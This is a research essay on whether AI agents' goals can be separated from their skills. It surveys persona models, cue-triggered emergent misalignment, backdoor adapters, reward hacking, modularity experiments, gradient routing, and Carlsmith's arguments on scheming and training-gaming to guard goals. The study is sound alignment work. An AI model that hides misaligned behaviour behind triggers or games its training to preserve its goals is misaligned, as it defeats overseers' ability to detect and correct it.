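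A planted behaviour is also unusually easy to separate from the rest of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and stored the behaviour in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds to the effect of the originals. They stored the training to conceal the behaviour in a second adapter. Anyone who has both adapters can remove them and recover the original model with all its skills. A model that developed a goal and the skills to pursue it during the same long training run would have no such boundary between them.

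### Goals as part of a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, propose instead that an assistant's goals belong to a character the network imitates, not to the network itself. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to imitate many characters, because predicting human writing requires predicting what people will say and do. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant.

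This account makes goals separable in one sense. All of the network's characters would share its knowledge and general abilities, and a different character could use them to pursue different goals. But each character combines goals with beliefs, habits and a way of speaking. For example, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the fine-tuning made the Assistant more like such a person.

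A model's beliefs about the Assistant can also change what the Assistant does. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to act as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. The document-trained models in *AuditBench* acquired their behaviours in much the same way. These dispositions resemble a pointed-to goal, one that points to the description of the Assistant in the network's world model.

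Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect this based on inductive bias. After pretraining, a network already contains flexible machinery for imitating agents with many different goals. Adapting that machinery is probably easier for gradient descent than building a new agent from scratch, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They also cite a comparison in which more than 99% of a trained assistant's features were already present in the pretrained network, though they caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to find. The argument could weaken as reinforcement learning takes up more of training, since networks can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any characters to imitate.

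There are several rival views about what else, if anything, in the network has goals:

- Operating system. The network is a neutral simulator, and only the characters have goals.
- Shoggoth, named after a fictional monster. The network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them.
- Router. A simple mechanism chooses which character to play, and its choices can serve a goal that no character has.
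- Actor. Another humanlike character is playing the Assistant and may distort the role for its own purposes.
- Narrative. The network is continuing a story, and the plot may corrupt the Assistant without the Assistant having planned it.

An example from Marks and colleagues illustrates the router view. Suppose engineers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows about the Games and lies. It could instead learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole would deceive its users, although neither its usual character nor the one it switches to would be lying. An engineer who inspected only the characters would find no dishonest goal to correct.

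In one experiment, Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect only its own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. If the coin landed heads, the model would calculate a probability with dice, and if it landed tails, the model would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to complete the user's message, so it was not writing as the Assistant. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, some with heads and tails swapped, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant preferred. The pretrained network behind it usually gave both outcomes about equal probability.

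Further training had therefore changed more than the Assistant's replies, which counts against the idea that a trained assistant is still a pure predictor of text. But most of the rival views can explain the result. The network may have acquired the preferences itself, the Assistant's traits may have carried over to other characters, or the network may have learned to expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues think the evidence counts against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because outside conversations a trained assistant usually continues text much as a pretrained network would.

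The persona account is also hard to refute. When an assistant behaves in a humanlike way, Marks and colleagues count this as support. When it makes mistakes no human would make, such as contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, they suggest that the network is trying and failing to play a plausible character. They may be right, but then strange behaviour alone cannot count against the account. They also say they are unsure how complete the account is.

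### Goals tied to context

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned language models on harmful examples and used several methods that developers have proposed for preventing emergent misalignment. The models then passed the standard tests, but many gave misaligned answers when a question contained a cue from the harmful training data. This differs from what we would expect if an assistant used one stored goal everywhere, because a change to that goal should then show up in every situation where it matters.

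In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model never gave a misaligned answer to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip instead. The table shows this and three other experiments.

| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
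|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes (GPT-4o) | A mention of fish or the sea | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three sample questions |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations (GPT-4o) | An instruction to answer in a Python template | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, followed by 10,000 helpful conversations (GPT-4o) | The same instruction | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A question framed as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

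The effect varied between models. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time in the teaching experiment. The fish-recipe model scored as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so this kind of misalignment can occur without a general loss of ability.

When the cue was present, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on topics unrelated to their training. The cue seems to activate a broad tendency that is otherwise inactive, since a narrow reflex, such as adding poison to fish recipes, would not produce this range of behavior. This fits the idea that a network can switch between characters better than the idea of a goal slot that always holds the same content. The slot could hold a conditional goal, such as "be helpful unless the sea comes up", but the goal would then include a list of contexts,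 and an engineer would have to know all of them to replace it.

The cues that activate a disposition can be hard to guess, and can depend on chance. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 questions about personal details, with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. They used a technique called inoculation prompting, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training in the hope that the model would connect the odd answers with the instruction and not adopt the character in general. Without the instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With it, they did so nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without it. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the behaviour. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models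 never named themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, although their training differed only in the random seed.

The problem was smaller when the training methods were closer to those that developers use for their main models. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, again with an instruction that explained the behaviour. When they repeated that instruction in the test, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

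All these experiments used small-scale fine-tuning on example answers, not reinforcement learning, and measured what models wrote in reply to questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar pattern in a setting closer to real training, where models learned to cheat on tasks through reinforcement learning and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on conversations then removed the misalignment on tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the models acted as agents. An edit that appears to replace a model's goal in conversation could fail in the same way, so researchers testing whether a goal is separable should also test the edited model while it carries out tasks.

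## What makes training produce separable goals?

The planner and the reflex agent from the maze example earn the same reward, so the reward cannot explain why training would produce one and not the other. Something else in the training process must favour one of them, and this is an inductive bias, just as favouring crosses over red things is. But it is a bias towards a kind of internal structure, and the theory of simplicity bias covers only functions. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ in how easily an engineer could replace their goal.

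### The argument for one fixed goal

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a forum post, argues that broad competence pushes training towards clean goal-directedness. A "wrapper-mind" is an agent in which one fixed goal governs everything else, so that all its knowledge and planning serve that goal. With R standing for the reward function, the argument has four steps:

1. In a narrow or stable environment, habits are faster than planning and often work just as well. A calculator doesn't need a goal to do arithmetic.
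2. If the training environments are varied enough, and some are completely new to the agent, any set of habits will fail somewhere, because whatever the habits collectively aim at will come apart from R in at least one environment.
3. Training keeps changing an agent that scores badly. The changes die away only when the agent represents R explicitly and pursues it.
4. Some environments offer few resources, and effort spent on anything except R then costs reward. Training therefore removes every other goal.

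The post presents this as a direction of travel. Training might stop halfway, as its author thinks evolution did with humans.

Shard theory is the rival view that an agent's values consist of many context-bound drives, or "shards". Reward strengthens each shard in the situations where it is active. One shard might take a maze agent towards nearby cheese and another towards the top right corner. Together they could produce the same behaviour in training as a single goal. According to the post, agents do go through such a stage, but training will probably move them beyond it.

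In the comments, a critic objects that the post merges the question of how an agent's motivation is organised with the question of what it is directed at. A clever wrapper-mind could pursue something that merely correlates with R, understand how training works, and score as well as an agent that pursues R, so selection for high scores can't distinguish them. An agent that stopped exploring or broke out of training would also receive few further changes. The critic adds that the claim is circular if "varied enough" means varied enough to produce an agent that pursues R.

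The post then gives a better version of the argument. Memory is limited, so in a sufficiently varied environment an agent can't store a habit for every situation. It has to devise new ones, and whatever part of it does this must be able to overrule old habits that have stopped working. The critic agrees that a capable agent needs such a part but doubts that it has to be in charge. A drive like "in an unfamiliar place, work out how to get back to a familiar one" could trigger general planning for a while, and the agent could then store the resulting habits and carry on as before.

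A test of only whether the agent can plan would not distinguish the two designs. An engineer could redirect the first by changing one goal. In the second, each drive supplies its own target whenever it triggers planning, so she would have to find all the drives.

### What varied training has produced so far

Experiments on small agents support parts of the argument. Varied training can largely eliminate a proxy, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, but only if the variety separates the proxy from the reward. Step 4 fits less well with Brown and Young's results, in which agents that met a wider variety of features pursued more kinds of object, not fewer. However, the reward changed between stages, so the experiment does not cleanly test the case of a single fixed R.

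Step 3 is the weakest. As the critic points out, further information about R could improve an agent's world model without changing its goals, as in deceptive alignment.

The claim about limited memory has mixed support. The Sokoban agents learned to plan, but their targets are not separate from the planning, and the Craftax agent seemed to rely on reflexes despite its many linked goals. These agents are tiny, and a supporter of the claim could always reply that their training wasn't varied enough.

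A more basic problem with this argument is that R never changes. An agent with one lifelong goal gains nothing from being able to hold a different one. Shortcuts that suit only R raise its score, which favours building the goal into the planning, much as Stockfish's endgame tables are useful only for winning. A wrapper-mind could therefore be completely single-minded and still hard to retarget. Training is more likely to favour replaceable goals, if it does at all, when the goal keeps changing.

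### Changing the goal during training

Biologists have studied this idea to explain why living things have distinct parts, such as hearts and livers, that can evolve separately. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of small neural networks that took input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four wide and two high. Certain patterns on the left half counted as a left object, and certain patterns on the right half as a right object. In one task the network had to detect whether both objects were present (left AND right), and in the other whether at least one was (left OR right).

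When the task was fixed, evolution produced networks without clear modules. Kashtan and Alon reported that when they switched the task between AND and OR every few generations, the networks evolved one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only the final part had to change after a switch. They called this set-up modularly varying goals because the goals differ but share the same subproblems.

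Such networks would adapt faster because only the final part has to change after each switch. If that part contains a tenth of the weights, evolution has to search only a tenth as many dimensions. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later described a simple mathematical model in which varying goals quickly lead to modular structure and also speed up evolution.

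In 2022 a team of alignment researchers tried to replicate Kashtan and Alon's neural-network experiment and mostly failed. Their networks were not modular with either fixed or varying goals, across many mutation rates, population sizes and ways of selecting parents. The replication was not exact, because the team simplified the original selection method and skipped a second experiment on logic circuits. But if the effect explains modularity throughout biology, it should still appear after such small changes.

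The team suggested that repeated switching between the same two goals may favour tangled networks tuned to that switch over modular ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a modular network needs four changes to go from AND to OR, all in its final part. A vast number of tangled networks also solve AND, and a few of them will happen to be just one change away from solving OR. If the goal switches only once, selection will not have favoured those few beforehand. After hundreds of switches, they will have left the most offspring because they recover fastest. But they have no short route to solving a new task, such as "left but not right", whereas a modular network again needs only a few changes in its final part.

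If this is correct, training should keep giving the network goals it has never had, while the subproblems stay the same. The team proposed this experiment but had not run it, and they couldn't rule out that their search had failed to find any modular networks. They also wondered whether a reinforcement learning agent would develop a module for its goal if its objective varied while it kept using the same navigation skills.

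Other evidence on varying goals is mixed. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used the same retina task and found that switching goals made networks more modular, although the effect weakened when the switches were too far apart. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports a model of gene networks with alternating targets in which modularity did not increase for any combination of settings. Modularity also did not increase in a variant where only half of the target alternated.

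A different pressure may be more relevant to agents that take instructions. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner propose that modules evolve when a gene network has to produce new patterns of activity under some conditions while keeping its old patterns under others. The same network has to handle every case, whereas with varying goals it has to change after each switch. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that this pressure increases modularity more in networks with fewer connections. A language model that follows different prompts with the same weights is in a similar position, so training on many instructions might lead it to keep its current task separate from its skills. This is an extrapolation from gene networks. It also concerns only goals given in prompts, so it gives no reason to expect trained dispositions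 to be equally separate.

### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues had a simpler explanation for modularity. Connections in a brain take up space and use energy, so evolution should favour networks with fewer and shorter ones, and such networks may be modular as a side effect. To test this, they evolved networks on the retina task with the goal fixed at AND. In half of the runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other half, it also favoured a smaller sum of squared connection lengths. This second criterion affected selection only 25% of the time, so correct answers remained more important.

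They ran each version 50 times for 25,000 generations. They then took networks that answered perfectly, changed the task, and counted how many generations evolution needed to reach a perfect score again.

| Typical result | With connection cost | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 56% of runs | 0% |
| Correct answers | 100% | 98% |
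| Generations to adapt from AND to OR | 3 | 65 |
| Generations to adapt from OR to AND | 12 | 222.5 |

Clune and colleagues also searched for good networks at every level of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect ones throughout, both tangled and modular. Correct answers alone therefore don't determine a network's structure, and the connection cost favors modular ones. This fits the definition of an inductive bias, except that the bias selects among ways of computing the same answer.

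The speed of adaptation is the result most relevant to goal encapsulation. If AND and OR stand for goals and the two detectors stand for skills, evolution could replace the goal in three generations without rebuilding the skills. The comparison slightly favours the modular networks because the connection cost still applied after the task changed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

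However, modularity as measured by Q is not always meaningful. Penalizing connections also raised Q on a task with no natural parts, in which the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. The effect also depends on how the pressure against connections is applied. When Clune and colleagues instead made mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one, the networks became neither sparser nor modular.

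*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found in further simulations that a connection cost also makes networks hierarchical, and that hierarchy helps them adapt even after accounting for modularity.

These networks had at most 23 units and evolved by mutation, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight at once. The usual penalty on large weights shrinks them regardless of the distance between the units they connect. The networks answered a question about eight pixels, and the "goal" was the experimenters' rule for scoring the answers, not something the networks pursued.

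### The same output from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that each draw a single, almost identical picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running a network on every pixel shows its entire behaviour, and plotting an internal unit's activity at every pixel gives a picture of what that unit computes.

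The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites from 15 images at a time and an evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that had generated those favourites. The second had the same architecture, but Kumar and colleagues started it from random weights and trained it by SGD to copy the skull.

Inside the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the mouth and eyes. Gradually changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. The SGD network has irregular internal patterns and becomes symmetric only at its output. Changing any of its weights distorts the skull in ways that make no sense.

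Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation a unified factored representation and the second a fractured entangled representation. "Unified" means that the network encodes each regularity once and reuses it, and "factored" means that it represents independent things separately. Both properties matter for encapsulation, because one edit to a unified goal redirects the agent everywhere, and if the goal is also factored, the edit doesn't change the agent's skills. The planner's stored target has both properties, while the reflex agent's pursuit of red has neither.

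They trace the difference to the order of learning. The Picbreeder network's ancestors produced symmetric images long before they produced anything like a skull, so later features could build on that symmetry. The SGD network was trained directly on the finished picture, so nothing in its training favoured learning symmetry first. This would be an unusual kind of path dependence, in which two ways of learning produce the same behaviour but different internal structures.

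The skull result may not generalise, because a network that draws a single picture can memorise it. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls might do better by encoding symmetry once, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data could have this effect. They mention that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right. We can't tell from GPT-4's answers whether it learned addition as a single skill or just has better coverage of separate cases.

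The two networks also differ in more than the training algorithm. People chose the Picbreeder images, and the evolutionary algorithm started with tiny networks and let them grow. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same kind of evolution produced much more bloated networks when used to copy finished Picbreeder images. This suggests that the fixed target, and not only SGD, is part of the problem. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with vision-language models and obtained a skull network in between the two. Its weights had fairly smooth effects, but none corresponded neatly to a mouth or an eye.

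Gradient descent can also produce more organised networks when given the right wiring. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave its weights new random values and retrained it. The result was partly organised, with many symmetric internal features. They got a similar improvement by starting with a dense network and repeatedly removing units that duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard methods of removing weights did not have this effect, even when they left the same number of weights. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and organisation declined quickly with more or fewer.

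Their measure is rough, though. They changed each weight slightly, asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull, and calculated the share of weights for which it did. A weight that hardly affects the picture would also count, so a high score could partly reflect robustness instead of well-separated features.

A follow-up by two of Kumar's co-authors comes closer to a test of insulation. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied what happens to the rest of a network's behaviour when further training covers only some of its inputs. One of their examples is the function y = |x|, which is symmetric around zero. A unified network can compute it as

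y = k × [ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)]

with k = 1. If further training uses only positive inputs and asks for a slope of 1.2, changing k to 1.2 gives the right answer there and keeps the function symmetric. Training back to a slope of 1 then restores the whole function. In an ordinary network, each round of training on positive inputs can also disturb the answers to negative ones. Lehman and Stanley trained networks back and forth in this way and found that unified ones forgot substantially less, both on such functions and on pictures.

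The advantage depends on whether the change fits how the network is organised. A new slope too far from the old one, or asymmetric examples, could break the symmetry. By analogy, an agent whose goal is neatly separate after one stage of training might lose that separation in the next, if the next stage rewards something the agent's existing parts cannot express. This remains a conjecture about goals, because none of these networks was an agent.

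### Building the separation in

Engineers can design separate parts into an agent instead of waiting for them to emerge in training. Ruiyi Zhang, Xaq Pitkow and Dora Angelaki trained reinforcement learning agents with different architectures on a navigation task. Agents with specialised modules for estimating the current state, valuing it and choosing an action learned and generalised better than agents with less specialised modules. This is some evidence that separating functions can improve competence. But a module for value doesn't necessarily contain the goal that drives the agent's actions, as the mismatch between actor and critic in CoinRun showed.

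Successor features, a design that André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, come closer to a built-in goal slot. Many agents learn a value Q for each action, which estimates the total future reward if they take it. If the reward changes, they have to learn all these values again. Barreto and colleagues split the value into two parts:

Q = ψ · w

- ψ (psi) lists how much of each feature the agent expects to encounter after an action, usually with later encounters counting for less.
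- w lists how much reward each feature is worth.
- The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results.

Suppose the features are coins and gems. Going left leads to three coins, so ψ(left) = (3, 0), and going right leads to two gems, so ψ(right) = (0, 2). If only coins are worth anything, w = (1, 0). Going left is then worth 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3 and going right is worth 0, so the agent goes left. If an engineer changes w to (0, 1), going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 2. The agent now goes right, although ψ hasn't changed and the agent has learned nothing new.

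The separation is only partial, because ψ depends on how the agent behaved while it was learning. Suppose the room on the left also contained five gems. An agent that learned ψ while collecting coins would have walked past them, so (3, 0) correctly predicts what it would pick up if it kept behaving that way. After the change to w, it would still go right for two gems and miss the five on the left. Its old goal still affects its predictions, which are part of the goal-pursuing engine.

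One remedy is to learn a separate ψ for each of several policies. If the agent has also practised collecting gems, its second set of predictions includes ψ(left) = (0, 5). It can then calculate each action's value under both policies and choose the action with the highest value, which is now to go left. Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the predictions are accurate, an agent choosing this way does at least as well as it would by following any one of its stored policies. It can still perform badly if none of those policies is close to what the new goal requires. The features also limit which goals w can specify. If ψ covers only coins and gems, no setting of w can make the agent seek blue rings, or value a gem only after it has found a coin, unless someone adds a feature for that.

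### Gradient routing

Successor features require a particular formula for the agent's values. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues propose a method that doesn't change the network's formula but controls which parts of the network learn from which data. In ordinary training, the network processes an example, and a signal travels backwards through it to determine how each weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies this signal at chosen points by numbers that depend on the example, usually 1, which lets the signal through, or 0, which blocks it. These numbers affect only learning, so the whole network still contributes to the output.

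An engineer training a maze agent could reserve one region of the network for crosses and another for rings. When an episode ends at a cross, she blocks the training signal to the ring region, and vice versa. The rest of the network learns from every episode. If the method works, disabling the cross region after training leaves an agent that still navigates but seeks only rings.

Cloud and colleagues did something similar with a reinforcement learning agent in a small grid world with two kinds of target. They localised the pursuit of each kind in a separate module and could then steer the agent towards either one. In 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues tested a variant on language models, confining biology knowledge to a dedicated set of weights and then removing those weights. Retraining the model to recover the knowledge took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning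 method.

With goals, each reserved region could learn a complete policy, including all the skills for reaching its target, while the shared layers do little more than process the image. The engineer could then switch between two goals but couldn't give the agent a third, and a navigation skill that one region learned later would not help the other. To check whether this had happened, she could freeze the shared layers and train a new, very small region on a third target. If the agent quickly learned to reach that target in unfamiliar mazes, most of the navigation skill would have to be in the shared layers.

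The engineer also has to decide in advance which episodes belong to which region. She can do this for crosses and rings because she put them in the mazes. But if an agent trained only on red crosses learns to seek anything red, every episode fits both the intended goal and the unintended one, so no way of sorting the episodes would put the two goals in different regions.

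## Can bias and encapsulation be evaluated separately?

Gradient routing can keep two goals apart only if the engineer knows which goals her training might produce. She therefore needs an answer about inductive bias before she can build in encapsulation. Whether anyone can evaluate the two properties separately depends on which of these questions they have in mind:

- Can the two properties vary independently, so that knowing one leaves the other open?
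- Can a researcher measure one of them without assuming anything about the other?
- Can someone judge an agent safe after evaluating only one of them?

Height and weight show how the answers can differ. Two people of the same height can have very different weights, although taller people are usually heavier. A doctor can weigh a patient without measuring their height, but needs both measurements to tell whether the patient is underweight.

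Inductive bias is a property of a training process, and researchers estimate it over many runs, whereas encapsulation is a property of one finished agent. To compare the two in a single agent, researchers have to look at the goal that the bias helped to produce. A goal here is a pattern in the agent's behaviour, and encapsulation concerns whatever inside the network produces that pattern.

### Four combinations of goal and structure

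The definitions allow any combination of bias and encapsulation, because a planner and a bundle of reflexes can each seek either crosses or red things. An engineer who wants her agent to seek crosses could therefore face four cases. In the table, "diffuse" is the opposite of encapsulated and means that pursuit of the goal is spread over many habits and skills.

| Goal and structure | What could go wrong | What correction is available |
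|---|---|---|
| Intended, encapsulated | A small change to the weights, by accident or by an attacker, could replace the goal and leave the agent just as capable | Restore the goal from a saved copy, and check it after each round of training |
| Intended, diffuse | Some habits may stop serving the goal in unfamiliar situations, and training in a new skill may alter the goal | Train further in the situations where the habits fail |
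| Unintended, encapsulated | The agent may pursue the wrong outcome with all its skills, in many situations | Overwrite the goal, if the engineer can find it and knows what to write instead |
| Unintended, diffuse | The agent may misbehave in some contexts but not others, so tests can miss it | Retrain in every relevant context, or discard the agent and start again |

The value of encapsulation depends on whether the goal is the intended one and, if it isn't, on whether the engineers have found it. Before anyone notices the problem, an agent with an encapsulated unintended goal may be the most dangerous of the four, because it would stay competent in situations where a collection of habits would fail. Once the engineers have found the goal, the same agent may be easier to fix than one whose unintended goal is diffuse.

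Knowing that a goal is encapsulated does not tell an evaluator whether the agent is good and needs protection or bad and needs correction. Tests in which the agent pursued the intended goal also leave open whether that goal will survive the next round of training. How the agent stores its goal matters little if nobody will change the weights again and the agent will work only in situations like those in the tests. Behaviour alone may then be enough for a narrower judgement, but language model agents rarely meet these conditions.

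The four cases may not be equally common. Carlsmith suggests that scheming could require cleaner goal-directedness than honest good behaviour does. In his example, training has made an assistant helpful, honest and harmless in response to short requests, and the assistant could earn much of its reward with well-chosen habits. A schemer, by contrast, must behave well because it calculates that doing so will bring it power, and it must be ready to stop when the calculation changes. Explicit reasoning must therefore control its habits. Carlsmith compares this with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. AlphaStar adapts to much of what happens in a game but is brittle in other ways, and it would need to be considerably more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan for power.

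He offers this only as an intuition. If he is right, one kind of unintended goal would be more common in agents with separable goals. Evidence that an agent is a tangle of habits would then also be evidence against scheming, though not against other unintended goals.

### Where the measurements depend on each other

Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. This assumes that the agent has what they call Boltzmann-rational preferences. The log-odds of a choice with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the assumption requires them to add up:

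log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C)

If an agent chooses a cross over a ring 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. If it also chooses a ring over a diamond 73% of the time, it must choose a cross over a diamond with log-odds of about 2, or 88% of the time.

Brown and Young tested the assumption on pairs they had left out of the fitting, and it held well for their agents. But the test uses each agent's average choice over 100 mazes, and an average can hide a dependence on context. Suppose an agent always goes to the cross when it starts on the left of the maze and always goes to the ring when it starts on the right. Over many mazes it chooses each object half the time, like an agent with no preference, so the two would get the same scores, even though the first is a clear case of diffuse structure. Researchers could detect the dependence on context by fitting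 separate scores for different kinds of maze and comparing them.

This method assumes that an agent behaves coherently, but not that it has a goal slot. An agent made up of reflexes that all depend on one detector for red could be perfectly coherent without one. A study of inductive bias therefore needs to assume little about encapsulation, as long as it checks for coherence and keeps incoherent agents in its results. Leaving them out would bias the sample, because agents with diffuse goals are probably the most likely to be incoherent.

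Studies of encapsulation depend more heavily on preference measurements. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from its reward function, so a researcher has to edit the agent and measure its preferences before and after to find out whether its goal has changed. If the edited agent wavers between objects, there may be no set of scores that describes its preferences, which makes the size of the change hard to define.

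An edit can also fail because of the training data. If an agent has only seen red crosses, its network may not distinguish a blue ring from other blue objects. Writing "blue ring" into its stored target would then fail even if the network stored the target in a clearly separate place. To separate these explanations, the researcher could first check whether the agent's activations differ between blue rings and other blue objects.

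Grafting depends on inductive bias in a less obvious way. The Craftax study, which also appeared as *Searching for Goals*, located "goal weights" by training the agent further on a new reward and noting which weights changed most. But many weight changes can produce the same new behaviour, and the optimiser determines which one occurs. The study also penalised the absolute size of each change, and the form of this penalty affects which weights change.

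Suppose that an agent has two weights, a and b, and that pursuing a new goal requires an effect of 10. Each unit of change in a contributes 2, and each unit of change in b contributes 1. If training minimises the sum of the absolute changes, it changes a by 5 and leaves b alone. If it minimises the sum of the squared changes, it changes a by 4 and b by 2. Both solutions produce the required effect. Researchers starting with the same agent would therefore conclude that the goal involves one weight if they used the absolute penalty, or two if they used the squared penalty.

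Repeated fine-tuning on one activity tended to change the same weights, but every run used the same optimiser and penalty, which could have favoured changes to those weights. Repeating the procedure with a different optimiser and penalty would show which weights still change most. Another control would keep the goal and train a new skill, such as crossing a new kind of terrain. If the same weights again changed most, they would not be specific to goals.

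### Does a goal stop changing once the agent seeks reward?

One influential argument about scheming makes a prediction about goals that holds only for a certain internal structure. Carlsmith, in *Aiming at reward-on-the-episode as part of a power-motivated instrumental strategy*, calls it the classic goal-guarding story. It concerns an agent whose goal extends beyond the current round of training, and which considers "training-gaming": deliberately doing whatever earns reward in order to serve that goal later. The story has three premises:

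1. The agent's goal will be better served if agents with that goal survive and gain power.
2. If the agent games its training, the goals that survive training will be ones it would want to see promoted. If it doesn't, they will be less so.
3. The surviving goals will later have enough power, with enough probability, to make the strategy worthwhile.

According to the crystallisation hypothesis, the strongest version of the second premise, the agent's goals basically stop changing once it starts to game its training. The reasoning is that an agent already seeking reward is using its skills for the goal that earns the most reward. Changing the goal slot would lower its reward, so gradient descent can improve only the skills.

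Carlsmith objects that this works best if the goal slot and the skills are quite separable. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years, after which a trillionaire will give him billions of dollars to spend as he likes. While he works, a machine adjusts his neurons to make whatever he just did more likely when he stacks better than expected, and less likely when he stacks worse. According to the crystallisation hypothesis, he can protect his values by stacking as well as he can, because the machine will then improve only his technique. Carlsmith finds it more plausible that the man would come to love good stacking and feel revulsion at a badly laid brick. His attention, tastes and impulses about bricks are part of both his skill and what he cares about.

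A little calculus shows what the goal slot contributes to the argument. Let J be the expected reward, which depends on the agent's goal g and its skill s. If one set of weights controls g and another controls s, and if no small change in g would raise the reward, then ∂J/∂g = 0 and training changes only s. Now suppose that a single weight w affects both. By the chain rule,

dJ/dw = (∂J/∂g)(dg/dw) + (∂J/∂s)(ds/dw)

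The part with ∂J/∂g is zero, but the other part is nonzero as long as the agent can still gain skill. Training therefore changes w, and the goal changes with it, even though a different goal would earn no extra reward.

A separable goal might not crystallise either. The researcher Katja Grace pointed out to Carlsmith that many long-term goals would give an agent the same reason to game its training. An agent that wants to maximise paperclips and one that wants to maximise staples would behave alike for now and earn the same reward. In the terms above, g sits on a plateau rather than a peak, so training neither pushes the goal away nor holds it in place, and it can "float around" under other influences. For example, if a penalty on large weights shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step and nothing opposes it, a weight will fall to 37% of its original size in 10,000 steps.

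A floating goal would undermine the agent's motive for gaming its training. A paperclip maximiser that expected training to turn it into a staple maximiser would have little reason to cooperate. The same problem would arise with the staple maximiser's goal, and with any other goal the agent might drift towards. Carlsmith guesses that the agent would not game its training at all if training would really change its goal this much and the agent knew it.

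A looser version of the hypothesis allows the goal to change a little. If training turned a paperclip maximiser into one that wanted only blue paperclips, the new agent would waste some resources on paint, but the original might still think it worthwhile to game its training. It is unclear whether real changes would be this mild. Carlsmith suspects that if training tolerates only slightly less than the maximum reward and goals keep changing, they will change a lot, until the agent is obsessed with bricks, for example. If training is more tolerant, he can imagine the agent ending up like an animal rights activist who, after decades of working on a factory farm, is hardened to the suffering around him but still willing to donate his wages. An agent might also game its training because resisting would change its goal even more.

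Evidence on whether values survive further training is mixed, and it mostly concerns agents that were not gaming their training. Brown and Young's maze agents kept some early preferences through a second stage of training, even though they had no understanding of their training, so persistence alone is not evidence of goal-guarding.

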